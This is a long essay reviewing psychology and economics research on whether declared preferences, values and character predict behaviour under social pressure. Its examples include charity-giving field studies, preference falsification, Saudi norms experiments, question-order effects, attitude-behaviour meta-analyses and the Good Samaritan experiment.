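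The researchers estimate the social pressure cost of giving nothing at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the unfamiliar charity, though the second figure is only marginally distinguishable from zero. In their model, this cost shrinks as the donation grows and disappears once the donation is large enough to seem acceptable. Someone who doesn't want to help can therefore prefer making a small gift to refusing.

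According to the model, about half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the collector. The average visit for the hospital left a household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10 and raised only 24 cents per household after costs. More people wanted to give to the hospital than to the other charity, but the hospital's visits did more harm because people found the hospital harder to refuse.

The model also implies that three quarters of the people approached had no altruistic feelings towards these two charities. This doesn't make them selfish, because about 90 per cent of Americans give to charity each year and many of these people had probably already supported other causes. DellaVigna and colleagues expect their results to apply to telephone appeals and charity banquets, where refusing is also awkward, but much less to appeals by post.

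The dollar figures depend on people knowing how they will respond to social pressure, which the forecasting experiments make doubtful. Households that avoided the collector do seem to have foreseen that they would give reluctantly or feel bad about refusing, perhaps because charity collectors are so familiar. Some of those who opened the door may still have been wrong about how easily they could refuse, but nobody asked them beforehand what they expected.

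### Paying to leave unseen

The households that kept their doors shut lost nothing by doing so, but Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, found that some people will pay to avoid a situation in which someone expects them to be generous.

In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to share with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Researchers had 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University play the game with $10 each. After each student had decided, but before the stranger knew anything about it, the researchers offered the student the option to take $9 and leave. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been any money to share.

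Eleven of the 40 took the $9. This is puzzling if people care only about how the money is divided, because a selfish student could have kept all $10 and a generous one could have kept $9 and given $1 away. In a repeat of the experiment, 9 of 21 students did the same. Across both experiments, 43 students had decided to give something, and 17 of them then paid a dollar to get out of giving.

The students might have left to escape responsibility for the decision, or because they took the offer as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. To test these explanations, Dana and colleagues ran a private version in which the stranger would never know where the money came from. Any gift would arrive with a note describing it as extra payment for taking part in the day's tasks. The students faced the same decision and got the same $9 offer, so they should have been just as keen to escape responsibility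 or please the experimenter, but only 1 of 24 left.

Students therefore seem to have left mainly to avoid disappointing somebody who knew about the money. But not all the generosity was for show, since 13 of the 24 students in the private version gave something even though the stranger would never know anyone had been generous. Hashimoto, Mifune and Yamagishi replicated the original experiment in Japan (*To Be Perceived as Altruistic*).

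Dana and colleagues compare their results with an older experiment by Samuel Gaertner. A caller whose voice suggested that he was Black telephoned white liberals and conservatives, pretending to have dialled the wrong number. He said he had used his last coin and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Counting only the calls in which he made the request would therefore overstate how helpful the liberals were.

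### Public and private preferences

Social pressure can also affect the statements that researchers compare with behaviour, because people hear what others say as well as see what they do. The economist Timur Kuran calls one result **preference falsification**, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes Kuran's definition of a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures".

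Preference falsification could explain why some revolutions surprise everybody. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. An otherwise unimportant event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then cause support for the government to collapse.

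In an imaginary village, ten people all dislike their ruler. The first will complain whatever the others do, the second will complain once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten end up complaining. If the second villager were slightly more timid and waited for two others, the first would complain and everyone else would keep waiting. A visitor would then find one opponent instead of ten, although all ten dislike the ruler as much as before.

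In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran extends the idea to recent political surprises, including the Arab Spring, the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. The explanation is plausible but easy to overuse in hindsight. Once a government has fallen, people have good reason to say they always opposed it, and this may be as false as their earlier praise. To show that people were hiding their views, researchers need to measure those views in private while people are still under pressure.

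### What Saudi husbands thought of one another

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this in Saudi Arabia, where few married women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29 in his group.

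In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid them for accurate guesses about how many others in the room had agreed. About three quarters guessed too low. Psychologists call it **pluralistic ignorance** when most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't.

A randomly chosen half of the men then learned the true figure for their group. Finally, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched Saudi women with jobs. About 32 per cent of the men who had heard the true figure chose the job service, compared with 23 per cent of those who hadn't. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. The rest had guessed correctly or too high, so the true figure gave them no encouragement.

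The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later. Among those who hadn't heard the true figure, 6 per cent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1 per cent said their wives had been interviewed for one. Among those who had heard it, the figures were 16 and 6 per cent. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work, and all these figures are based on the husbands' reports.

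Another experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, this time with women, avoids this weakness. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Some of the women were first told that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. About 33 per cent of these women chose the malls, compared with 18 per cent of the others. According to the company's records, about 26 per cent of the informed women turned up for the mall job, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

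In both experiments, the researchers told people only what others thought, and many of those people then behaved differently. This is strong evidence that expected disapproval had been holding some of them back. But learning that most men approve of women working could also have persuaded some doubters that it is a good thing. The researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again, but they found the same estimated effect when they left out the few men who had opposed women working, so changed minds probably explain little of the effect.

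About two thirds of the men who learned the true figure still chose the gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job. Agreeing that women should be *allowed* to work is also a fairly weak commitment, since a man can agree and still hope that his own wife stays at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely replicated the underestimation of support, but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. The 87 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that 87 per cent of husbands were acting against their values when their wives stayed at home.

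The misunderstanding could have lasted without the men lying to one another. In a further national survey, many said that they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who rarely discussed it misjudged the others by far the most. They could, however, see whose wives went out to work, and in one of the researchers' surveys only 4 per cent of the men had a wife who did. A man who judged his neighbours' views by their behaviour would have wrongly concluded that nearly all of them disapproved.

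### Counting what people won't say

The men's answers were anonymous, but some might still have said what they thought researchers from a foreign university wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues used a **list experiment** to check for this in their national survey of about 1,500 men. This method estimates how many people hold a view without asking any of them to admit it.

Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees a short list of political positions that are controversial but not shameful, and each person reports only how many they support. The other group does the same with a list that also includes the sensitive position. Because the groups are alike on average, any difference between their average counts should come from the added position. If, in an invented example, the first group averages 2.1 positions and the second 2.9, about 80 per cent of people support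 the sensitive one.

A man who answers "three" hasn't said which three items he supports, so he can be honest about the sensitive one at little risk. The protection fails if he supports everything on the list, because his answer then reveals that he supports the sensitive item. A good list therefore includes positions that few people would support together. The method also assumes that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people count the others.

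When asked directly, 82 per cent of the men in the Saudi survey supported women working outside the home. The list method put support at 80 per cent, which suggests that the men were mostly honest with the researchers. The comparison can't rule out moderate dishonesty, because people's counts vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the sensitive item. With 750 people in each group and counts that typically differ from the average by about one, the list estimate could easily be ten points too high or too low. But even ten points of exaggeration would leave a large majority in favour.

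Another limitation of list experiments is that they give a percentage for the whole group and can't identify who holds the view, so a researcher can't use one to check whether a particular man acts on his private opinion.

### Communist reporters and American reporters

A private answer can still depend on how someone asks for it. In 1948, researchers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist journalists in to report freely to their own countries, and whether a communist country like Russia should do the same for American journalists. They varied which question came first. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the results in 1950, and *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives the figures for both questions in each order.

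| Should these journalists be allowed in? | Communist question first | American question first |
|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists in the United States | 36% | 73% |
| American journalists in the communist country | 66% | 90% |

*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark et al., 2020) gives the first figure as 37 per cent, but the difference is small compared with a gap of more than 35 points. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least a third of Americans would have answered the communist question differently depending on what came before it.

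The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters will feel inconsistent, or look unfair, if they then refuse to admit Russian ones. If so, the effect should depend on how the person answered the first question, not just on having heard it. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, tested this with national surveys conducted between 1976 and 1980. Asking about Russian reporters first reduced support for admitting American reporters, but only among people who had just said that the Russians should be kept out.

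Smith found a similar pattern in a 1982 survey about a compulsory year of national service. Of the people asked about men first, 43.4 per cent strongly favoured service for men, compared with 33.1 per cent of those asked about women first. The drop came wholly or mainly from people who opposed service for women and then, apparently, felt they should treat men the same way.

Stark and colleagues retested the even-handedness effect in surveys of 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. The effect appeared wherever the conditions they thought necessary were present, and its strength varied with features of the national culture. Education made no difference.

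It isn't clear from the percentages how much of this is social pressure. People may adjust their second answer because they don't want an interviewer to think them unfair, which would make that answer less sincere. Or the first question may remind them of a principle they really hold and hadn't thought to apply, in which case the second answer may be more considered.

*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* concludes that many of these people had no "true" view for a survey to find. They had some sympathy for press freedom and some for national security, and the first question brought one or the other to mind. This seems right for many of them, but their answers didn't depend only on the order of the questions. American journalists had more support than communist ones in both orders, and some people presumably had firm views that no reordering would have changed. Smith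 suspected that people with weak attitudes were the most easily swayed, but found only slight evidence for this.

### When the statement is the mistake

When people's behaviour doesn't match what they declare, social pressure may have changed the declaration rather than the behaviour. Turchin treats any such gap as a sign that pressure has changed the behaviour. Suppose Erna's host asks what she thinks of the stew, and she says it is delicious but leaves most of it on her plate. She doesn't like the stew, and the food she left is better evidence of this than her compliment. Nobody would conclude instead that she loves stew but that this has little influence on what she eats.

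Researchers can sometimes prove that what people say about themselves is false. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, distinguish questions of fact, which have a true answer for each person, from questions of opinion. Whether someone voted is a fact, and in Michigan it is on public record, so researchers can catch false claims of having voted. There is no such record of whether someone truly thinks voting is a duty. People who exaggerate their voting may well exaggerate their sense of duty too. Researchers who took them at their word would then find them failing to live up to a value they never held very strongly.

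People's stated opinions may differ from their behaviour only because social pressure changed what they said. The best available check is to reduce that pressure, as private answers did in Asch's task, and see whether the gap closes. For example, some people praise a charity in public but don't donate. If they admit in private that they don't much care about it, that explains why they don't give. If they still say in private that they care deeply, there is a real gap between their opinion and their behaviour.

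The Saudi study shows that the opposite mistake is also possible. If a husband privately thinks his wife should be free to work, but he tells his neighbours that women belong at home and she stays at home, pressure has changed both what he says and what he does. His words and actions match, so comparing them would not reveal the pressure.

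## How much do declared values and character predict behaviour?

If preferences explain little of what people do, then knowing people's values should hardly help predict how they will act. Psychologists have tested this since the 1930s. For about 40 years the results mostly supported Turchin's view, but predictions improved a good deal once researchers noticed that they had been comparing the wrong things.

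### Words and deeds

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was widespread. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask each place whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

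LaPiere's study can't show that attitudes don't predict behaviour, though many people take it as proof. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, an objection that Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, trace to a critic writing in 1973. A correlation also requires differences between people, but nearly every business served the couple and gave the same answer to the letter, so nobody can tell whether the most prejudiced owners were the most likely to turn the couple away. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere found a gap between people's true attitudes and their questionnaire answers, not between their attitudes and their behaviour.

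The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that the hotel owners in LaPiere's study may not have been inconsistent. Turning away a polite couple at the desk is harder than rejecting a whole group by letter, so a mildly prejudiced owner might reject the group but still accept the couple. This is plausible for LaPiere's hotels, but it doesn't explain every gap between what people say and what they do. In one experiment, some people agreed to give money to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical, then refused when it was real. If Campbell's explanation applied, they should have cared less about giving than the people who agreed both times, but their attitudes were just as favourable.

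If the owners did give way because the couple was present, social pressure made them behave better than they said they would. A more recent study by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson found something similar at bed and breakfasts. Owners were more likely to refuse or ignore an email about a honeymoon if it seemed to come from a man marrying another man. When the researchers telephoned a different set of owners, all of them accepted the booking, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation.

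Later researchers measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people and still found only a weak link. In 1937 Stephen Corey asked students what they thought of cheating, then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had almost no correlation with how much they cheated. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of such studies and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. He concluded that there was "little evidence to support the postulated existence of stable, underlying attitudes".

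### Matching the question to the act

Two people can like their church equally, though one gives money and the other gives none but organises the picnic. A researcher who looks only at donations will think the second is a hypocrite. Most of the studies Wicker reviewed had this problem, because they measured a broad attitude, for instance towards an ethnic group, and then a single act the researchers happened to be able to observe.

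Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that researchers should compare attitudes with behaviour that is equally general or specific. A general attitude should predict a general pattern of acts, and an attitude towards a particular act should predict that act. They had tested the claim about general attitudes in 1974 by measuring people's attitudes to religion and asking which of 100 religious acts they performed. The attitudes were usually poor predictors of any one act, but their correlations with the total across all 100 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. Participants reported their own behaviour, so some may have exaggerated their piety in both sets of answers. But that would also have raised the correlations with single acts, so it can't easily explain why attitudes predicted the total so much better.

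People's attitudes towards a specific act predict it better than their general attitudes do. The best test of this comes from eight studies that compared the two as predictors of the same act. Stephen Kraus combined them in 1995 and found an average correlation with behaviour of 0.54 for attitudes towards the act and 0.13 for general attitudes.

*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) explains a simple way to interpret these correlations. If half of a group favour doing something, and half of the group, not necessarily the same people, do it, then the percentage of those in favour who act is 50 plus 50 times the correlation. At a correlation of 0.13, about 57 per cent of those in favour act, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. At 0.54, the figures are 77 and 23 per cent.

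*Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, Kraus's review of 88 studies, found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, held them steadily or had formed them from direct experience. Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people have something at stake. In an experiment that Ajzen and colleagues describe, students could oppose a proposed graduation exam by signing a petition, volunteering to help or pledging hours of work. The correlations between attitudes and single actions ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and from 0.60 to 0.74 among the third it would affect most.

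Matching the question to the behaviour arguably makes prediction too easy. In another study, researchers asked people how they felt about exercising for 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next fortnight, and then asked a fortnight later whether they had done it. The correlation was 0.53, but a question that specific is close to asking people to forecast their own behaviour. An observer who knows only that someone values their health is much less able to predict whether they will go running on Tuesday. Wicker was right that a broad value is a weak guide to a single act, and this matters for Turchin's argument. But the broad value predicts the overall pattern of behaviour quite well, so Wicker was wrong to infer that it might not exist.

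### What pressure does to the link

Turchin's claim is about disrupted situations, so the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour may be less relevant than how much it falls under pressure. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) combined 797 studies to measure this. The correlation was 0.41 when social pressure and the difficulty of the behaviour were both average, and 0.30 when both were one standard deviation higher (each higher than in roughly five cases out of six).

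Pressure and difficulty together therefore weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour, but don't come close to eliminating it. The gap described above between people in favour and everyone else shrinks from about 41 percentage points to 30. Some of that drop may have little to do with people abandoning their preferences. For example, people are under strong pressure to finish high school. If nearly everyone finishes, including those who hated it, attitudes can't predict much about who finishes. But few of these studies are likely to have involved pressure as intense as Milgram's, and the correlation could be lower in conditions like his.

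Preferences may guide behaviour at least as much in unstable surroundings as in stable ones. In *Habit and intention in everyday life*, Ouellette and Wood (1998) combined earlier research on how well past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and concluded that it does so in two ways. When people have practised something well and the context stays constant, they repeat it automatically. When the context is unstable or difficult, they usually have to decide consciously, and their intentions guide what they do.

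On this account, a regular commuter may drive to work out of habit, regardless of their current opinion of driving, and act on that opinion only when the road closes. Turchin's view is nearly the opposite, that a stable situation makes preferences look more powerful than they are. Both could be partly right, because people have a reason to think when a road closes but very little chance to do so when an experimenter keeps saying "please continue".

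Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do. Paschal Sheeran combined several earlier meta-analyses in 2002 and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. Most of the failures are people not doing what they intended to do. People who don't intend to exercise, use condoms or have a cancer screening rarely do, but between 26 and 57 per cent of those who intend to do these things don't follow through.

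A correlation of 0.53 doesn't prove that the intention caused the behaviour, since someone who already goes running will both intend to run and do it. Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore collected 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so changing intentions evidently does change behaviour, but only by about half as much.

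Much of the remaining gap arises because people forget to act on their intentions. When researchers ask people why they didn't do what they intended, forgetting is a common answer. Asking people to decide when, where and how they will act makes them much more likely to do it, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests. This suggests that many people who fail to follow through did want to act.

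### Schwartz's values

Declared values are broader than attitudes and intentions, and are supposed to guide people across situations. Schwartz's surveys measure values by asking people how much they care about things like tradition, novelty or the welfare of those close to them. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz chose behaviours that ought to express each of ten values, and compared how often people performed them with how highly the same people rated the values. Each set of behaviours was most closely related to the value it was meant to express.

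Values predicted behaviour strongly for tradition and stimulation (excitement and novelty), but only weakly for benevolence, security, conformity and achievement. Bardi and Schwartz suspected that social norms caused the difference. Almost everyone is expected to help a sick relative, so even people who care little about benevolence do it. Few people are expected to go skydiving, so those who go mostly want to. If they are right, social pressure hides people's values mainly by making people who don't hold a value behave like those who do.

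An act can also express more than one value, or express different values in different people. One person may volunteer at a hospital out of kindness and another to impress an employer. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, explain that such cases can cancel out, so that the act correlates with no value even though each volunteer acted on one.

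One study distinguishes a *value trait*, how important something is to a person in general, from a *value state*, how important it is to them at a particular moment. Seven times a day for a week, the researchers asked 374 people what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how important nine values had been to them while doing it. The answers covered 9,416 activities and showed meaningful links between values and what people were doing. The method captures ordinary behaviour that researchers wouldn't think to list. But someone who has just been helping a friend will naturally say that helping was important to them, so these links are weak evidence that the value came first.

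Following people over time is a better way to find out whether values or behaviour came first. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025) reports that elementary school children's values predicted their behaviour at the next measurement, except that valuing order and tradition didn't predict disciplined behaviour. Children who behaved supportively also came to value supporting others more later on. Part of the correlation between values and behaviour may therefore come from people valuing what they already do. The exception for discipline fits Bardi and Schwartz's suspicion about norms, since adults in a classroom demand discipline from everybody.

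### The ceiling of 0.3

The figure that Turchin takes from Ross and Nisbett comes from research on character. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued that the correlation between people's personality test scores and their behaviour, or between their behaviour in one situation and in another, seldom exceeded 0.30. Richard Nisbett later raised this limit to 0.40. Many psychologists concluded that personality traits hardly mattered, which led to decades of debate.

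The figure has held up fairly well as a description of single acts. Skimina and colleagues cite a study that compared five broad personality traits with 200 everyday activities. Even for the ten activities most closely related to each trait, the average correlation ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion. These averages are probably too high, because they include only the ten highest correlations out of 200.

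In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that single acts were the wrong thing to predict, because luck plays too large a part in them, as it does in a student's answer to one exam question. He had people record their feelings and behaviour over several weeks, and found that averages over many days were far more consistent than records from single days.

Suppose researchers score how friendly each person is on many occasions, and the scores from any two occasions correlate at 0.3. Then 30% of the variation between people on one occasion comes from lasting differences between them, and the other 70% comes from whatever was particular to that occasion, such as a headache or a rude waiter.

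Now average ten occasions for each person. The lasting differences are the same every time, so they still contribute 0.3. The accidents partly cancel out, which leaves a tenth of their variation, or 0.07. Lasting differences now make up 0.3 out of 0.37, and a second average over ten new occasions would correlate with the first at

10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81.

So people can have stable characters even if the correlation between single occasions is no higher than 0.3. If we split people into a friendlier half and a less friendly half by their average friendliness over the first ten occasions, about 80 per cent of the friendlier half would also be in the friendlier half over the next ten, assuming the averages follow a bell curve.

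But averaging doesn't make behaviour on the next single occasion much easier to predict. With the same numbers, a person's average over ten occasions would correlate at only about 0.49 with their behaviour on the eleventh, and even an endless record would reach only about 0.55. An employer can learn a lot from such a record about how someone will behave over a year, but it is much less useful for guessing how a stranger will respond to one unprecedented request, which is the kind of decision that worries Turchin.

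Mischel reasonably replied to Epstein that averaging over many occasions of the same sort may show only that people behave consistently in that sort of situation, for instance that a student who is punctual for lectures this month will be punctual next month. He and Philip Peake studied several kinds of conscientious behaviour among college students, including punctuality and keeping tidy notes. Even after averaging each kind over repeated occasions, they found that the typical correlation between two kinds was only about 0.13.

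That low figure means tidy notes barely predict punctuality, and it casts some doubt on the idea of a generally conscientious person. But general conscientiousness is real enough to show up in a broad record of someone's life, because the same arithmetic applies to kinds of behaviour as well as to occasions. If any two kinds correlate at 0.13, two averages that each cover ten different kinds should correlate at about 0.60.

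### The seminarians

Darley and Batson's experiment with seminary students is probably the best-known evidence that situations matter more than character, and Turchin cites it too. Its details are less one-sided than the two percentages people usually quote.

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) drew on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and another religious official pass an injured man and a despised outsider helps him. They wondered whether the two religious men passed by because they were thinking about religion, were in a hurry or were religious for the wrong reasons. To test all three explanations, they first used questionnaires to measure whether students at Princeton Theological Seminary saw religion mainly as a means to other things, as an end in itself or as a search for meaning.

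Over three days in December 1970, students came in one at a time to record a short talk. About half were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan and the rest on what jobs suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to another building. He told some that they were late and had better hurry, some that people there were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. The assignments were random. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

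Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help, which included telling someone in the next building about the man.

| Condition | Offered help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Expected now | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Late | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 10 of 19 | 53% |
| Talk on jobs | 6 of 21 | 29% |

The famous contrast in helping rates, 63 per cent among the least hurried students and 10 per cent among the most hurried, is based on 18 people. Across all 40 students, hurry had a correlation of -0.37 with helping. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.1 to -0.6.

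Several students stepped over the man on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan, and Darley and Batson concluded that the topic of the talk made no significant difference to whether students helped. But students who had been reading the parable helped nearly twice as often as the others. The correlation between topic and helping was 0.25, and in a study this small, it has to be above about 0.3 before researchers can rule out chance. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether thinking about a value affects behaviour, though the result leans towards an effect.

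None of the three kinds of religiousness predicted who stopped. This is weaker evidence that character doesn't matter than it sounds, because all the students had chosen to train at a seminary, and the questionnaires asked why they were religious, not how much they cared about strangers. The measures did seem to predict how students helped. Some refused to leave the man even after he had told them several times that he had taken his medicine and only needed rest. They wanted to take him for coffee or tell him about the strength to be found in Christ, while he grew more and more worried that the next student would arrive. These helpers tended to hold more orthodox beliefs, but the correlation of 0.63 could easily be far off because it is based on only 16 helpers.

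Darley and Batson didn't think the hurried students were callous. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them said the man might have needed help, but many hadn't realised this as they walked past. Others seemed anxious when they arrived and had apparently decided not to stop. The students were hurrying because the assistant had told them that someone was waiting, so stopping for the man meant letting that person down. Such a student is like Erna, who can't be both polite and honest about the apple. His behaviour shows which obligation he put first that afternoon, but very little about how much the other one mattered to him.

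### Situations on the same scale

Critics of personality research usually reported its results as correlations, but reported the results of famous experiments as percentages. A correlation of 0.3 sounds weak and a fall from 63 to 10 per cent sounds enormous, but readers can't compare the two until both are on the same scale.

In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer compared the effects of situations with those of personality by converting several classic results into correlations. These included the effects of hurry and of other bystanders on helping, and the effect of distance on obedience in Milgram's laboratory. The correlations were all between 0.36 and 0.42, so the effects that had convinced psychologists of the power of situations were about as large as the supposed upper limit on the effects of personality. Some readers concluded that situations don't matter either. Funder and Ozer call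 this a disastrous misreading, as they thought both kinds of effect were important.

Squaring correlations is part of the reason that declared values and character seem to predict behaviour poorly. Mischel complained that a correlation of 0.30 accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. Funder and Ozer show the problem with squaring through a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates 0.447 with the total winnings, and the dime's correlates 0.894. Squaring these gives 20 and 80 per cent, which makes the dime look four times as important. It matters only twice as much, as the original correlations indicate, because it is worth ten cents and the nickel five. Turchin's readers should check whether any claim that preferences explain only a small percentage of behaviour relies on a squared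 correlation.

Famous experiments are unusual, so averages across whole fields are more informative. Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota (2003) summarised a century of social psychology and found an average correlation of 0.21. A similar but smaller survey of personality research found the same average. A later project collected 708 correlations from both fields, each combined from several studies, and three quarters of them were below 0.29. A correlation at Mischel's ceiling of about 0.30 would therefore be fairly strong for these fields.

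| Relation | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude and a single act | 0.13 | Ajzen and colleagues |
| Taking a drug such as ibuprofen and pain relief | 0.14 | Funder and Ozer |
| Average result in social psychology | 0.21 | Funder and Ozer |
| Attitude and behaviour, high pressure and difficulty | 0.30 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Hurry and helping (ignoring the minus sign) | 0.37 | Darley and Batson |
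| Attitude and later behaviour, all studies | 0.38 | Kraus |
| Height and weight of American adults | 0.44 | Funder and Ozer |
| Intention and behaviour | 0.53 | Ajzen and colleagues |
| Attitude to an act and that same act | 0.54 | Ajzen and colleagues |

The published averages are probably too high, because journals prefer striking results, but this applies to both fields.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the correlation depends on how strong the experimenter makes the pressure. The difference between Milgram's standard version and the one with no orders converts to a correlation of about 0.64, well above Funder and Ozer's range. Personality researchers, by contrast, have to work with the differences that already exist among their subjects, who are often all students. We can't conclude from these numbers that persons and situations matter equally in general. But we also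 can't infer from the large Milgram and Darley results that preferences play a small role, because the ordinary correlations between attitudes and behaviour are about as large as most of those results.

Small correlations can also matter a great deal in the long run. Brent Roberts and colleagues compared how well personality, intelligence and social class predict divorce, success at work and early death, and found that the three did about equally well. For early death, no correlation was above 0.24 and most were below 0.10, yet few people would say that social class has no real effect on how long people live.

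### If this, then that

Mischel spent much of his later career explaining how people could be both inconsistent and predictable. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he had observers at a summer camp spend several weeks recording what each child did and what had happened just before, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult.

For example, one of the children, Anna, might shout on eight out of ten occasions when other children tease her but on only one out of ten when an adult warns her, while Ben might do the reverse (the numbers are invented). Their averages are identical, so a test of general aggressiveness would find no difference between them. If we used their reaction to teasing to predict their reaction to warnings, we would get both of them wrong. But someone who knew both children could predict with some confidence which one would shout in each situation.

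The camp records showed that many children had patterns like these, which were moderately stable over the summer. In 1995 Mischel and Shoda proposed that such patterns, of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour", are a large part of personality. They attributed the patterns to how each person interprets a situation and to the goals and expectations it brings to mind. Ben may hear an adult's warning as a threat, while Anna hears it as advice.

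If each person has a stable pattern of behaving differently in different situations, as Mischel and Shoda argue, we should expect their behaviour to shift when their surroundings change. Only a shift that doesn't fit the person's own pattern would count against the account. But to predict what someone will do, an observer has to have seen them in a situation at least roughly like the new one. We can't use the account to predict which of two people will give way to an experimenter in a grey coat if neither has ever met anyone like him.

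### Over the years

When researchers give Schwartz's surveys to the same adults more than once, they generally find that people keep much the same order relative to one another. Those who cared most about tradition at the start, for example, still tend to care most about it later. Michele Vecchione and colleagues found considerable stability of this kind in young Italian adults over eight years, a period in which many people leave home, start work and have children.

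Everybody could come to care more about security while their ranking relative to one another stayed the same, so a stable ranking doesn't show that people's values haven't changed. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a study of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 that tested how well their values predict their age. Each person took the survey only once, so if older people turn out to care more about authority, they may have changed as they aged, or they may have cared about it since childhood because they grew up in a different time.

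Survey answers can also be stable because people remember how they like to describe themselves, but the amount of money or work people give is somewhat stable too. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues measured how much the same villagers in Vietnam gave to a shared project at four points between 2005 and 2011. Some decisions were about paying or working for a real bridge, and another was part of an experimental game. People who gave more at one time tended to give more at the others, even years later and in a different kind of decision. The link was far from perfect, but it would be hard to explain if generosity depended only on the situation.

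Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand found something similar in online games. People who cooperated in one kind of game tended to cooperate in others, and to do so again months later. But these games are anonymous and calm, the sort of controlled setting where Turchin would expect stable results.

### Do people have characters?

Some philosophers have drawn a conclusion almost as strong as Turchin's. Gilbert Harman in 1999, and John Doris in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, used the same experiments against virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. Their argument runs roughly like this:

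1. A person with a virtue such as compassion would act compassionately in most situations that call for it, even when something minor gets in the way.
2. Experiments show that minor things, like being a few minutes late, have a large effect on whether people help.
3. So most people don't have virtues of this kind.
4. So it is a mistake to explain what people do by such traits, or to rely on them in a crisis.

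Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character. Doris allowed that people have stable but narrow *local* traits, such as being honest in exams or brave at sea.

Defenders of virtue ethics often accept the third step but deny that it undermines their theory. Aristotle thought virtue was difficult and took years of practice, so he wouldn't have expected to find it in most passers-by. On this view, the one late student who stopped may have been compassionate, while the other nine had not yet become so. The reply is consistent, but if virtue is that rare, we can't use it to explain the everyday decency of people who don't have it.

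A better objection concerns the evidence for the second step. Gopal Sreenivasan pointed out that testing a claim about consistency requires watching the same person in different situations, but Darley and Batson saw each student only once. Their results show that hurry changed how many students helped, but they don't show whether any particular student was reliable. The six in ten who helped when they were not in a hurry might do so every time.

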